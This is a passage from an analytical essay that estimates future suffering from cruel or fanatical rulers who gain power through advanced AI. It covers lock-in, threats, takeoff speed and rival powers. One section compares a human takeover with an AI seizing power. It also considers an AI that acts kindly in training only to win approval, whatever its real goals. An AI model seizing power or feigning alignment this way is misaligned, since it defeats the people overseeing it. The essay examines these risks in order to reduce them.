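| | Malevolent only | Fanatical only |
|---|---|---|
| Wants others to suffer for its own sake | 50% | 50% |
| Wants it for millions of people or more | 10% | 50% |
| Still wants it after whatever reflection takes place | 60% | 70% |
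| Accepts no trade or substitute | 60% | 90% |
| Has AI that complies | 80% | 80% |
| **a** | **1.4%** | **13%** |

Multiplying any five guessed probabilities tends to give a small number, so it matters whether the rows are correlated. Someone who seriously wants millions to suffer is unusual, and is less likely than an ordinary sadist to change their mind or settle for puppets that cannot suffer, so I set the probabilities in the lower rows fairly high. I would not be shocked if the right figure were 10 percent for malevolent controllers or 40 percent for fanatics, or if the right figures were ten times lower than those in the table.

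For a controller who is both, using the fanatic's column with 80 percent in the first row gives 20 percent. Some controllers who are neither are still retributivists. If 6 percent of the controllers who are neither sincerely hold that view, and one in ten of those would act on it with real victims, a is 0.6 percent.

That small chance matters because 80 percent of controllers in the previous section's example were neither malevolent nor fanatical. Retributivists among them would be deliberately cruel in about 0.5 percent of all cases. The figure is 0.2 percent for purely malevolent controllers, who make up 14 percent of the total, about 0.3 percent for purely fanatical ones, and 0.8 percent for those who are both. An estimate that covers only malevolent or fanatical controllers could therefore miss more than a quarter of the cases of deliberate cruelty.

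### Making it last

Buhler argues that malevolent rulers are more likely than others to seek lock-in. Altruistic people tend to doubt themselves and would want to leave later generations a choice. People who gain control by accident and have shallow goals would not plan for the far future. A malevolent ruler has a reason to make their control permanent and no scruples about doing so.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives historical examples of rulers who wanted their order to last. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, had the other gods' names erased, and gave his monuments names that promised they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion came back and people pulled down many of the monuments. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich.

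These examples fit fanatics better than sadists. Decent people also try to constrain future generations. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and Althaus and co-authors want a founding charter for the age of AI that bans the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering everywhere. Buhler's argument supports a moderately higher d for malevolent controllers, and a somewhat higher d still for fanatics, who want their doctrine to outlive them. A narcissist may only want to stay in charge, and even one who never died could get bored or soften.

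Akhenaten failed because he died and his successors disagreed with him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would remove these obstacles. A ruler could store an exact description of their values, or even a digital copy of their mind, in many places. Error-correcting codes, which use spare data to repair damaged data, would keep the copies identical. AI systems would run the institutions, and whenever one of them drifted from its original goals, others could compare it with a stored version and replace it. If no rival were strong enough to destroy it, an institution like this could pursue nearly any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

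Their case for lock-in depends on AI that reliably does what its makers intend, but a human would need that anyway to hold sole control. They argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and it might require sacrifices. One way to stop values from drifting is to have most AIs do only their jobs, a few work on technology and none think about ethics. That would be a terrible sacrifice for a ruler who cared about discovering the truth, but a fanatic would hardly notice it.

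If the chance of wanting permanent lock-in is 70 percent for malevolent controllers, 90 percent for fanatics and 40 percent for other controllers, and half of all attempts succeed, then d is 35, 45 and 20 percent respectively. It covers the period after the twenty years included in P(c). If a ruler stays in power but gives up cruelty, the estimator should count this as a failure of d and must then leave it out of a.

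Others would put these figures much lower. Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, gives odds of roughly 1 in 30,000 that totalitarian rule over the whole world will ever become permanent. With the earlier middle estimate of 3.6 percent for sole control, a d of 35 percent implies a chance of about 1.3 percent that somebody will hold the world permanently, nearly 400 times Clare's figure. Not every such regime would be totalitarian, but even if only one in ten were, the estimates would differ by a factor of almost 40. Some of this gap must come from disagreement about whether anyone will gain sole control. For d alone, anything from 5 to 60 percent seems defensible.

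## Deliberate cruelty compared with indifference

Whether a sadistic ruler or an indifferent one would cause more suffering depends on the formula's last two factors, f (the fraction of resources that goes to producing suffering) and i (the amount of suffering produced per unit of those resources). For example, a sadist who ruled the world might keep a few torture chambers and run everything else like a normal country, while a ruler indifferent to suffering might run an economy full of miserable workers because their labor was cheap.

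### What f and i depend on

The value of i depends on how bad the pain is, how many minds the resources support, and how much of the time they suffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a digital workforce's computing power runs processes that can feel, that these are in distress a tenth of the time, and that the distress is a hundredth as bad as the worst agony. Then i is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If a torturer filled the same computers with minds constantly in the worst agony, i would be 1, which is 10,000 times as high, although the pain itself would be only 100 times as bad.

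Few torturers would get close to 1. For example, a torturer who wanted to watch human beings suffer would have to spend much of the budget on food, prison cells and doctors to keep the victims alive.

In a growing economy, a cruel ruler keeps f high only by making new victims. A fanatic who condemned 1 percent of today's population would have about 80 million victims. A human body uses about 100 watts, so together they would use 8 billion watts, or 0.04 percent of the roughly 20 trillion watts that humanity uses now. If the ruler later collected the Sun's entire output, the same victims would account for less than a trillionth of a percent of it.

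Suppose one cruel ruler in fifty wants as much suffering as possible and uses half of all resources to cause it, while the other 49 use almost none. The average f is then 1 percent, and nearly all the deliberate suffering comes from a kind of person who may never have existed. An indifferent ruler's f does not tend to shrink this way as the economy grows, because a bigger economy needs more workers.

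### Why deliberate suffering might dominate

Althaus and co-authors suggest in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that deliberately inflicted suffering plausibly makes up most of expected future suffering. As technology improves, powerful people control more of what happens, so outcomes depend more on what they want and less on nature or accident. Starvation and infectious disease kill far fewer people than in 1800, largely because people now have the means to prevent them. A civilisation with much better technology could get rid of almost any suffering that nobody wanted, so the suffering that remained would be there because somebody wanted it.

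People who want others to suffer also look for ways to make the suffering worse. Executioners in imperial China cut some prisoners to death slowly, and executioners in England hanged, drew and quartered traitors, although a quick death would have removed the prisoner just as well. A farmer who cages hens, by contrast, gains nothing from their pain and would have no reason to refuse a breed that felt none if it cost the same.

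This makes incidental suffering easier to remove. Anyone who cared about the hens could offer to pay the difference. A ruler who filled new planets with wildlife for its beauty might not mind if someone else kept the animals from starving. But a fanatic who wants sinners to suffer would refuse any such offer.

### Why incidental suffering might dominate

The fall in disease and starvation is less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly benefited people, who could pay for medicine or vote for sewers. Over the same two centuries, technology made factory farming possible, and the animals could not pay or vote for better treatment. Somebody in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong. Digital workers would be in much the same position as farmed animals, and people might find it even harder to sympathise with them.

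Indifferent controllers are also far more common than cruel ones. By the figures in the previous section, about 98 percent of controllers would never act on a wish for others to suffer on a large scale. Many of these would look after their workers, but even if half did, the indifferent half would still greatly outnumber the cruel controllers.

Whether this matters depends on whether useful work requires suffering. Pain makes animals avoid injury, which is presumably why it evolved. A designer of digital workers might be able to get the same caution without the pain, and a worker that enjoyed the job might do it better. If painless workers were also the cheapest, f would be close to zero under any ruler who wasn't cruel. If they cost 1 percent more, a ruler who cared slightly would pay the difference, but an indifferent one wouldn't. Nobody knows which design will be cheapest. If digital minds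 can't suffer at all, most of the potential victims of indifference couldn't be harmed, but a cruel ruler could still make humans suffer.

Cruel and fanatical rulers also cause incidental suffering. In the Nazi medical experiments and those at Unit 731, imperial Japan's biological warfare unit, the subjects were bound to suffer terribly and die. Their suffering was incidental insofar as the researchers wanted the data and not the suffering. Althaus and co-authors note that such experiments have not given regimes much advantage so far, but that future fanatics might benefit greatly from making digital minds work regardless of how much they suffer. An estimate therefore needs separate entries for the incidental and the deliberate suffering that fanatics cause.

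### The break-even

The two cases can be compared by asking how much worse cruelty has to be, per unit of resources, to make up for being rare. Multiplying all the factors before f and i gives a probability-weighted share of the world's resources. For illustration, suppose this share is 0.1 percent for deliberate cruelty and 30 percent for indifference. Suppose also that the cruel use 1 percent of their resources in ways that cause suffering and the indifferent use 10 percent. The totals are equal when

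0.001 × 0.01 × i(cruelty) = 0.30 × 0.10 × i(indifference)

The expected suffering from cruelty is 0.00001 times its intensity per unit of resources, and the expected suffering from indifference is 0.03 times its intensity per unit of resources. For the two to be equal, suffering from cruelty must be 3,000 times as intense per unit of resources.

A gap that large is possible. The digital workforce described above had an i of 0.0001, so a perfectly efficient torturer would produce 10,000 times as much suffering from the same computing power. Cruelty would then cause more than three times as much suffering as indifference. But if half of the workers' computing power ran processes that feel, and those processes spent half their time in distress a tenth as bad as the worst agony, i would be 0.025. The torturer's advantage would fall to 40 to 1, and indifference would cause 75 times as much suffering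 as cruelty. Both descriptions of the workforce are plausible.

The figures from earlier sections give deliberate cruelty more weight relative to indifference than the illustration does, at least under sole control. Multiplying each motive's probability by a and d gives about 0.6 percent for all kinds of deliberate cruelty. If half of the other controllers are indifferent and their arrangements have a 24 percent chance of lasting, the figure for indifference is about 12 percent. This is about 20 times the figure for cruelty, compared with 300 times in the illustration, and it lowers the break-even from 3,000 to a little under 200.

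The table also gives guesses for f and i. Most sadists, and retributivists without dark traits or fanaticism, would run out of people they wanted to hurt, so both groups get a low f.

| Under sole control | Chance of acting and lasting | f | i | Millionths of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent only | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fanatical only | 0.12% | 1% | 0.3 | 4 |
| Both | 0.36% | 1% | 0.3 | 11 |
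| Neither, but retributivist | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **All deliberate cruelty** | **0.6%** | | | **15** |
| **Indifference** | **12%** | **10%** | **0.001** | **12** |

The near tie is a coincidence. Raising i for indifference to 0.01 would make incidental suffering eight times as large as deliberate suffering, and no evidence rules that out. The rows for cruelty are a little more informative. About 70 percent of the deliberate suffering comes from people who are both malevolent and fanatical, although they make up only 4 percent of controllers, and purely malevolent people contribute almost nothing. That ranking depends on f being ten times as high for fanatics as for sadists, and it could easily change if a few sadists wanted to torture as many victims as possible.

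### What past atrocities can settle

Althaus and co-authors also compiled deaths from mass violence since 1800. They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the ten deadliest account for 68 percent of those deaths. They then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths by who was responsible.

| Responsible | Deaths | Share |
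|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| In neither category | 39 million | 15% |
| **Total** | **253 million** | |

Eight of the ten worst atrocities involved fanaticism. The exceptions were the First World War and the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents cut off workers' hands as punishment. The Congo is a good historical model of an indifferent ruler with a profitable workforce because the main motive there was greed.

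The data include only deliberate killing. Althaus and co-authors left out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because nobody intended them. Adding these famines as 57 million unintended deaths raises the total to 310 million and lowers the share of deaths from deliberate killing by fanatics to 56 percent.

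The share is 66 percent if the victims of the Great Leap Forward are counted with the other 174 million, and 56 percent if they aren't. They belong in a count of all deaths under fanatics, because Mao was a fanatic and the Great Leap Forward was his project. But for comparing cruelty with indifference, the relevant count is of deaths that someone wanted, which excludes them.

Other choices matter less. For the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China that killed over 20 million people, the data include deaths from hunger and disease, probably about half the total, because the records don't allow a clean separation. Removing 10 million of these deaths from both totals would lower the original 69 percent only to 67 percent. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. Including them along with the famines would lower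 the share to about 51 percent, though a count that went back that far would also have to include other early atrocities.

Althaus and co-authors leave out animals, although they call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. If the death of each of the 70 billion land animals that people killed for meat in 2020 counted as a thousandth of a human death, that year's total would equal 70 million human deaths, and less than four years of meat production would outweigh all the atrocities in the table combined. Anyone who gives animals even that much weight has to conclude that most of the harm people have done so far was incidental.

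Because the table leaves out unintended deaths, it can't show that intended harm is more common than unintended harm or will become so. The argument for leaving them out is that intended deaths are evidence of what people want, while deaths from famine and old age are not, and that what people want will decide the future once technology is good enough. The table is quite good evidence about who commits mass murder. Its finding that fanatics are behind deliberate killings isn't circular, since people also kill for land, money or strategic advantage, and the data could have shown mostly that.

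Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering. North Korea has caused perhaps a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, so it would be a very small entry in the table. Yet it has 26 million inhabitants, nearly half malnourished, and a network of camps where guards torture prisoners. It would rank far higher by person-years of misery, much of which is a by-product of the regime's efforts to stay in power.

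### Rulers who only want to conquer

Some readers of the fanaticism essay objected that the Mongols needed no ideology to commit some of the worst massacres in history. Genghis Khan wanted an empire, and he tolerated different religions within it. European colonisers mostly won because they had better weapons, and might have conquered the same places whatever they believed. On this view, ideology often accompanies a conflict that would have happened anyway.

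This has some force as history. Germany's grievances after 1918 might have led to another war without Hitler, although it is hard to see how they would have led to the Holocaust. It is a weaker guide to the worst futures, because a pure conqueror has no wish to torment anyone. Such a person massacres one city to frighten the next into surrendering, and would have no reason to do so once in control of the whole world. A conqueror would also be willing to bargain. So conquerors hardly belong in the deliberate rows of the table under sole control. People who expect a future Genghis Khan should instead raise their estimate for indifference, since an emperor who regards subjects as a resource might treat a digital workforce much as Leopold treated the people of the Congo.

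### Whether an AI in charge would be worse

Stopping a human from seizing the world may not make things better if an AI with its own goals takes over instead. In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse. He warns against comparing an average AI with an average human, because only those that would actually seize power matter here.

Human values vary a lot, but we know roughly what people like, such as friendship, games and comfort. We are much less certain what future AIs will value. Even if the average AI were kinder than the average human, AIs bad enough to seize power could be much worse than humans who would do the same, because the worst AIs might be further from the average.

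Davidson then partly retracts this argument. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and human control, and only somewhat on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would show that its developers had failed to make it obedient, but they might have had more success in making it kind. A human who takes over the world, by contrast, probably has strong dark traits. Humans are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge, and also to make stupid and very damaging mistakes, for instance when another party threatens them. Davidson considers this incompetence very important, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid most of the mistakes.

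Some readers objected to the comparison because, if alignment is hard, an AI will act kindly in training whatever its goals are, since kindness earns approval. Its behavior in training would then tell us little about what it would do if it controlled the world. Davidson's argument is much stronger if alignment turns out to be easy. Others pointed out that an AI is more likely than a human to kill everyone, because most human desires involve other people, and even a tyrant usually wants people around to fear him. They added that a human ruler's cruelty might stay local.

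Several of these replies compare how bad each future would be overall, and so count extinction as a disaster. An estimate of expected suffering has to treat extinction differently, because dead people don't suffer. A human tyrant needs frightened subjects, which makes extinction less likely but torture more likely. Making people suffer is also a poor way to achieve most other goals, so an AI with strange goals would rarely have a reason to do it on purpose.

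A human takeover looks worse than an AI takeover on deliberate suffering, and here Davidson's case is fairly strong. The two are much closer on incidental suffering. An AI that cared only about its own projects might run vast numbers of worker programs, and if those could suffer, it would have no more reason to spare them than an indifferent human would. Davidson gives no figures and doesn't separate the two kinds of suffering, so we can't tell from the essay which takeover would cause more suffering in total.

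### Cruelty that goes wrong, and kindness that nearly works

A tyrant's AI that fails to carry out its orders might still cause terrible suffering, depending on how it fails. Buhler argues that a small error in giving an AI humane values could ruin most of what makes a future good, whereas a small error in giving it cruel values might leave the result just as terrible. The argument draws on DiGiovanni's point that suffering is simpler than most of the things people value. Many people think a good world needs happiness, freedom, friendship and truth together, and would find a world of mindless pleasure disappointing, but mindless agony alone would make a world about as bad as it can get.

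Buhler adds that a failed attempt to build an AI with Hitler's values could be much worse than anything Hitler would have chosen. For example, an AI might learn to hate the same people without learning that he wanted them gone, and so keep them alive to suffer.

This weakens one of the discounts in the previous section, the 80 percent chance that a cruel ruler's AI would comply. If a quarter of the failures still led to mass suffering, the chance of mass suffering would rise only to 85 percent. But if those failures were ten times as bad as what the ruler wanted, they would add more than 60 percent to the expected suffering. Simplicity makes such errors possible but doesn't make them likely, since an AI that misunderstood its orders might also misunderstand what suffering is, and spend a galaxy's resources on machines that scream but feel nothing.

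Near misses occur in the opposite situation, when people try to build a kind AI and almost succeed. An AI that cares only about paperclips has little use for living people, but one that shares most human values will keep a great many minds alive, so a mistake about how to treat them could hurt them all. For example, it might have learned that people must never die but not that their lives must be bearable.

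The suffering in a near miss is incidental because nobody wants it. It can also happen without a malevolent controller, so most of it belongs in a separate estimate of suffering from AI accidents. The exception is suffering that results when a controller gives an order that goes wrong and can't be reversed. A controller who could still correct the AI would presumably do so unless they didn't care, and then the suffering would count as indifference.

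### Threats and war

Threats can lead people who take no pleasure in cruelty to cause extreme suffering on purpose. For example, a ruler who doesn't care about digital minds might threaten to create a billion of them and torture them unless a rival who does care hands over some territory. Nobody suffers if the rival gives in, but if the rival refuses, the ruler may carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. The suffering is deliberate, since by then the ruler wants it to happen, and i could be close to 1 because the aim is to do what the rival hates most.

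Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that somebody makes a threat like this, a 20 percent chance that the other side refuses, and a 25 percent chance that the threatener then carries it out. The chance of the suffering is then 0.5 percent. That is close to the 0.6 percent for deliberate cruelty under sole control, although that cruelty would be locked in and continue, while a threat might end after one demonstration.

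Fanatics make this worse because their threats are credible but, Althaus and co-authors argue, their promises are not. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. If giving in to a fanatic doesn't bring safety, the other side has less reason to give in, and people are more likely to carry out a threat that has been refused.

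The same distrust is one of five common causes of war that Althaus and co-authors discuss. They think fanaticism aggravates it and three others: overconfidence, leaders who don't bear the consequences of fighting, and sacred values that rule out compromise. Fanaticism does little to worsen the fifth, which is that each side hides its real strength and resolve. Wars between powers with advanced AI could involve far more victims than any past war, and wars in space might last extraordinarily long. Most of that suffering would be a by-product of each side's effort to win, but a fanatic's hatred could easily add deliberate cruelty to prisoners. A ruler with sole control has no rival to threaten or fight, so threats and wars belong in the part of the estimate that covers a divided world.

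## How the speed of AI progress and the number of rival powers change the estimate

Most of the figures so far are for a world with a single ruler. If power is divided, a cruel ruler commands only part of the resources and has rivals who might interfere, but there may be several cruel rulers at once. Whether power is divided depends a good deal on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

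### How a small lead becomes decisive

In the newsletter post *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) puts American AI companies nine months ahead of Chinese ones in November 2026, up from three to six months, though this is a commentator's impression and not a measurement. At the ordinary pace, a nine-month lead would be worth nine months of progress, which would hardly let one country dominate another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of progress squeezed into a decade. At that pace, the same lead would be worth seven and a half years of ordinary progress.

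An intelligence explosion could make a lead even more valuable. AI systems would take over AI research and build better AI systems, which would do the research faster, using roughly the same stock of computer chips. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave "10 years of progress in six months" as a rough picture of this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. At that pace, a company would finish its intelligence explosion three months before a rival nine months behind started its own.

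Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) measures this by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes six months. The AI researchers then get twice as much done per month, but the next doubling requires more work.

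- If the ratio is 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much work and takes about four months, and the one after that takes three.
- If the ratio is 1, every doubling takes six months.
- If the ratio is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work and takes a year, and the one after that takes two years.

Davidson gives one reason why current estimates of the ratio may be too high. Some improvements help more in bigger training runs, and companies have been making their runs bigger every year, but they could not do this much during an explosion. In Davidson's made-up example, a company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the 2026 scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. Davidson considers the correction small. With those numbers, the ratio falls by about a quarter, which would change the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle only if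 the uncorrected ratio was below about 1.3. AI companies have the data to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

Even ten years of extra progress might not be enough to rule the world. Martin thought a country would need a military lead worth a century or more before it could count on winning a nuclear war. A lead in software also has to become a lead in weapons and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish explosions in intelligence, technology and industry, and the industrial explosion needs mines and power stations, which satellites can see. Rivals who notice in time could threaten war or demand a share.

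Outsiders may not notice an intelligence explosion, though. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. That reason is sensible, but withholding such evidence means that outsiders could learn of an explosion late. If the explosion took six months, a parliament that needs a year to pass a law could not act in time to check it.

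Theft makes sole control of transformative AI less likely. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A successful theft would erase most of the lead in a day and leave two powers where there might have been one. Whether this lowers the expected suffering depends on who the thief is.

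### What a slow takeoff changes

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one scenario that could follow the first AGI, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and real-world effects arrive slowly. Nobody would then get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and armies, courts and voters would have years to adapt.

But more people would get hold of the technology in a slow takeoff. According to Parekh, Chinese companies have kept up partly by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips in data centres just outside China and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and the American companies moved to block all three. A cruel regime could try the same routes, and a slower takeoff gives it longer to find one that works. A slow takeoff therefore lowers the chance that one cruel person gains total control, but raises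 the chance that at least one gains some power through the technology.

The two worlds might also select for different rulers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading power, argues that putting ultimate power in one organisation invites fierce contests inside it, which often favour malevolent people who will do anything to get to the top. If competing for control of the whole world raised malevolent people's advantage from ten times to thirty, the chance of a malevolent controller in the earlier calculation would rise from 17 to 38 percent. The claim is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, without data.

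Timelines, meaning how long it takes to reach transformative AI, are separate from takeoff speed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that longer timelines are worse for fanatics because their disadvantages compound. Besides having poor judgement and few allies, as described earlier, fanatics drive away talent. Nazi Germany lost many of its best scientists to the countries that later defeated it, and Russia has lost large numbers of educated people since 2022. Fanatics who force their AI systems to agree with them may also fall behind competitors with truth-seeking systems.

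The effect could be slow. If a fanatical state's economy grows one percentage point a year less than everyone else's, its share of world output falls by only 13 percent between 2026 and 2040, and with a gap of three points it falls by about a third. Extra years also give new fanatical movements time to form and democracies time to decay, as they have been doing since about 2004 by the usual indices. The argument doesn't apply to malevolent people who aren't fanatics, since a cynical psychopath can hire good scientists and believe what they report. Longer timelines probably hurt today's fanatical states, but the whole estimate shouldn't be cut for that reason.

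### How likely a fast takeoff is

Erdil puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the explosion above 50 percent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

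Recent progress fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one, but it doesn't prove that takeoff will be fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason at length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. But the companies' computing power was growing during all this progress, and nobody has seen how much of the progress would continue if that growth nearly stopped, as it would in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

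The companies might also choose to go slower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he wants to collaborate on such measures, and he published Anthropic's loss curve there. He also points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the later stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable. If only careful companies observed the limit, their lead over careless ones would shrink.

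### Which world is likelier

The world has had several competing powers for nearly all of history. Even at the height of American dominance after the Cold War, North Korea kept its sovereignty and built nuclear weapons. The fanaticism essay argues that AI may not change this, since several American companies and China are competing to develop it and none has an insurmountable lead.

The essay also cites a January 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 74 percent chance that transformative AI will lead to a multipolar world. The question was "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?" (2023), where a singleton is a single dominant power. Forecasters gave the singleton a 50 percent chance around the beginning of 2025, 33 percent by that November, and 26 percent by January 2026. Only 59 people had taken part by November 2025, and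 even the January figure predates nearly all the progress of 2026.

The rule for settling the question makes the forecast even less useful. Under the rule, as quoted by Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, the answer is yes if more than half of world economic output can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system within five years of the first transformative AI. The answer would therefore be yes if two hundred independent governments rented one American model that did most of the world's work, even though nobody had sole control, and no if a dictator conquered the world with a dozen different systems. Beside a related question, will_aldred (2024) lists a Metaculus forecast of only a 6 percent chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. That is nearer to the 1 to 10 percent range for sole control given earlier.

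Computing power favours the US over China, though by how much depends on what you count.

| Comparison | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site against Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre | 7% |
| Total computing power of the chips Huawei makes against Nvidia's | About 4% |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres | About 43% |

The first line comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Using satellite images of cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. The second line comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The third uses figures from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and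 Schaabi, 2026), which counts 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the US. This line overstates China's position because many of those data centers don't house AI chips and Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

If an intelligence explosion came soon, China would probably have much less hardware to run it on than the United States. That makes American dominance more likely than the size of the two economies would suggest. It doesn't give any one American company sole control, because the others have large data centres too, so one person would still need a coup or something like it to turn national dominance into personal rule.

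The number of rival powers is a geopolitical question, and forecasts of it deserve less trust than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions that Kokotajlo made for the years up to 2026. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't. I would treat any probability of a divided world between 50 and 90 percent as reasonable.

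### The share in cruel hands

If suffering is proportional to the resources that cruel people hold, we can compare the two worlds by those people's expected share of the world's resources. This is the chance of each situation multiplied by the share that a cruel ruler would hold in it, added up across situations.

Take a 10 percent chance of sole control, at the top of the earlier range, and a 17 percent chance that the controller is malevolent. The controller holds everything, so the expected share is 0.10 × 0.17 × 1, or 1.7 percent. Now take a 75 percent chance of a divided world and a 50 percent chance that a cruel power persists in it with 1 percent of all resources. That gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.01, or 0.375 percent. (The remaining 15 percent covers everything else, such as extinction, a takeover by AI or a world government that answers to its citizens.)

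On these inputs, sole control accounts for more than four times as much expected suffering as a divided world. The two would be equal if the cruel power's share were about 4.5 percent, since 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.045 is roughly 1.7 percent, the figure for sole control. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan together have about 0.5 percent of world output, one ninth of that 4.5 percent share.

The break-even share falls as the chance of sole control falls. If that chance is 3.6 percent, the earlier middle estimate, instead of 10 percent, the share drops to 1.6 percent. If it is 1 percent, the share is below half a percent. For anyone who doubts that one person could take over the world, a medium-sized tyranny is a greater concern than a global one.

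The cruel power could be a major one such as the US, not only a small pariah state. The earlier table gave a chance of about 6 percent that a few people control the US without dominating the other powers. If 17 percent of such rulers are malevolent and the US has a quarter of the world's resources, that case alone adds about 0.26 percentage points to the expected share, not much less than the 0.375 percent above.

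Takeoff speed changes several inputs at once. The next table is only an illustration. In the line for sole control, "cruel" means malevolent, as above.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sole control | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the controller is cruel | 17% | 17% |
| **Expected cruel share from sole control** | **3.4%** | **0.85%** |
| Chance of a divided world | 50% | 85% |
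| Chance that a cruel power persists | 50% | 60% |
| Share it holds | 1% | 2% |
| **Expected cruel share from a divided world** | **0.25%** | **1.0%** |
| **Total** | **3.65%** | **1.9%** |

A fast takeoff is about twice as bad as a slow one in this estimate, and the danger comes from a different source. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is, but their disagreement has a limited effect on the total, which is about 2.1 percent with a 15 percent chance of a fast takeoff and about 2.8 percent with a 50 percent chance. Even if a slow takeoff carried no danger, raising the chance of a fast one from 15 to 50 percent would multiply the total by only 3.3. Erdil's figure also covers just three years. A fast takeoff could still come in 2040, so his chance of one at any date is presumably higher, and the gap between him and Kokotajlo smaller. Doubts about whether cruel rulers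 would act on their wishes affect the estimate far more.

### Why a cruel regime might survive among rivals

The chance that at least one cruel power persists among stronger neighbours can reach 50 percent even if each small power is unlikely to be cruel and last. If there are twenty small powers and each has an independent 3.5 percent chance of being cruel and lasting, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent. If each holds 1 percent of resources, the expected share held by lasting cruel powers is 0.7 percent. This is higher than the 0.5 percent implied by a 50 percent chance of a single such power, because more than one might last.

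The regime's citizens probably couldn't remove it. Nonviolent protest has brought down many governments, as the fanaticism essay acknowledges, but not the most totalitarian ones. AI would make this even harder because it could watch every citizen, write the propaganda and replace police who might refuse to shoot protesters.

Outsiders may not be able to remove it either. North Korea's economy is about 30 billion dollars, around a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons have been enough to deter an invasion. The essay suggests that future technology, or the distances between settlements in space, could favour defenders even more. If so, a power with 1 percent of the resources might hold off one with fifty times as much. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more. If it helps attackers more, small tyrannies would be short-lived.

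Many powers that could intervene won't want to. The US stayed out of the Second World War until late 1941 and, according to the essay, might never have joined if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor. People worry about imperialism, value other countries' right to govern themselves, or don't care enough about strangers to go to war for them. They may care even less about digital minds that might not feel anything. Powers sometimes help a tyrant, as the Allies helped Stalin against Hitler. A norm against invading other countries prevents a great deal of suffering in ordinary times, and it would be hard to make an exception for the worst regimes without others abusing it.

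### When suffering isn't proportional to resources

The result also depends on which resource is counted. North Korea has about 0.3 percent of the world's people but only about 0.03 percent of its output. If the victims are human, population share is the better guide to how much suffering a regime can cause. If they are digital, computing power matters most, and a poor country might have almost none.

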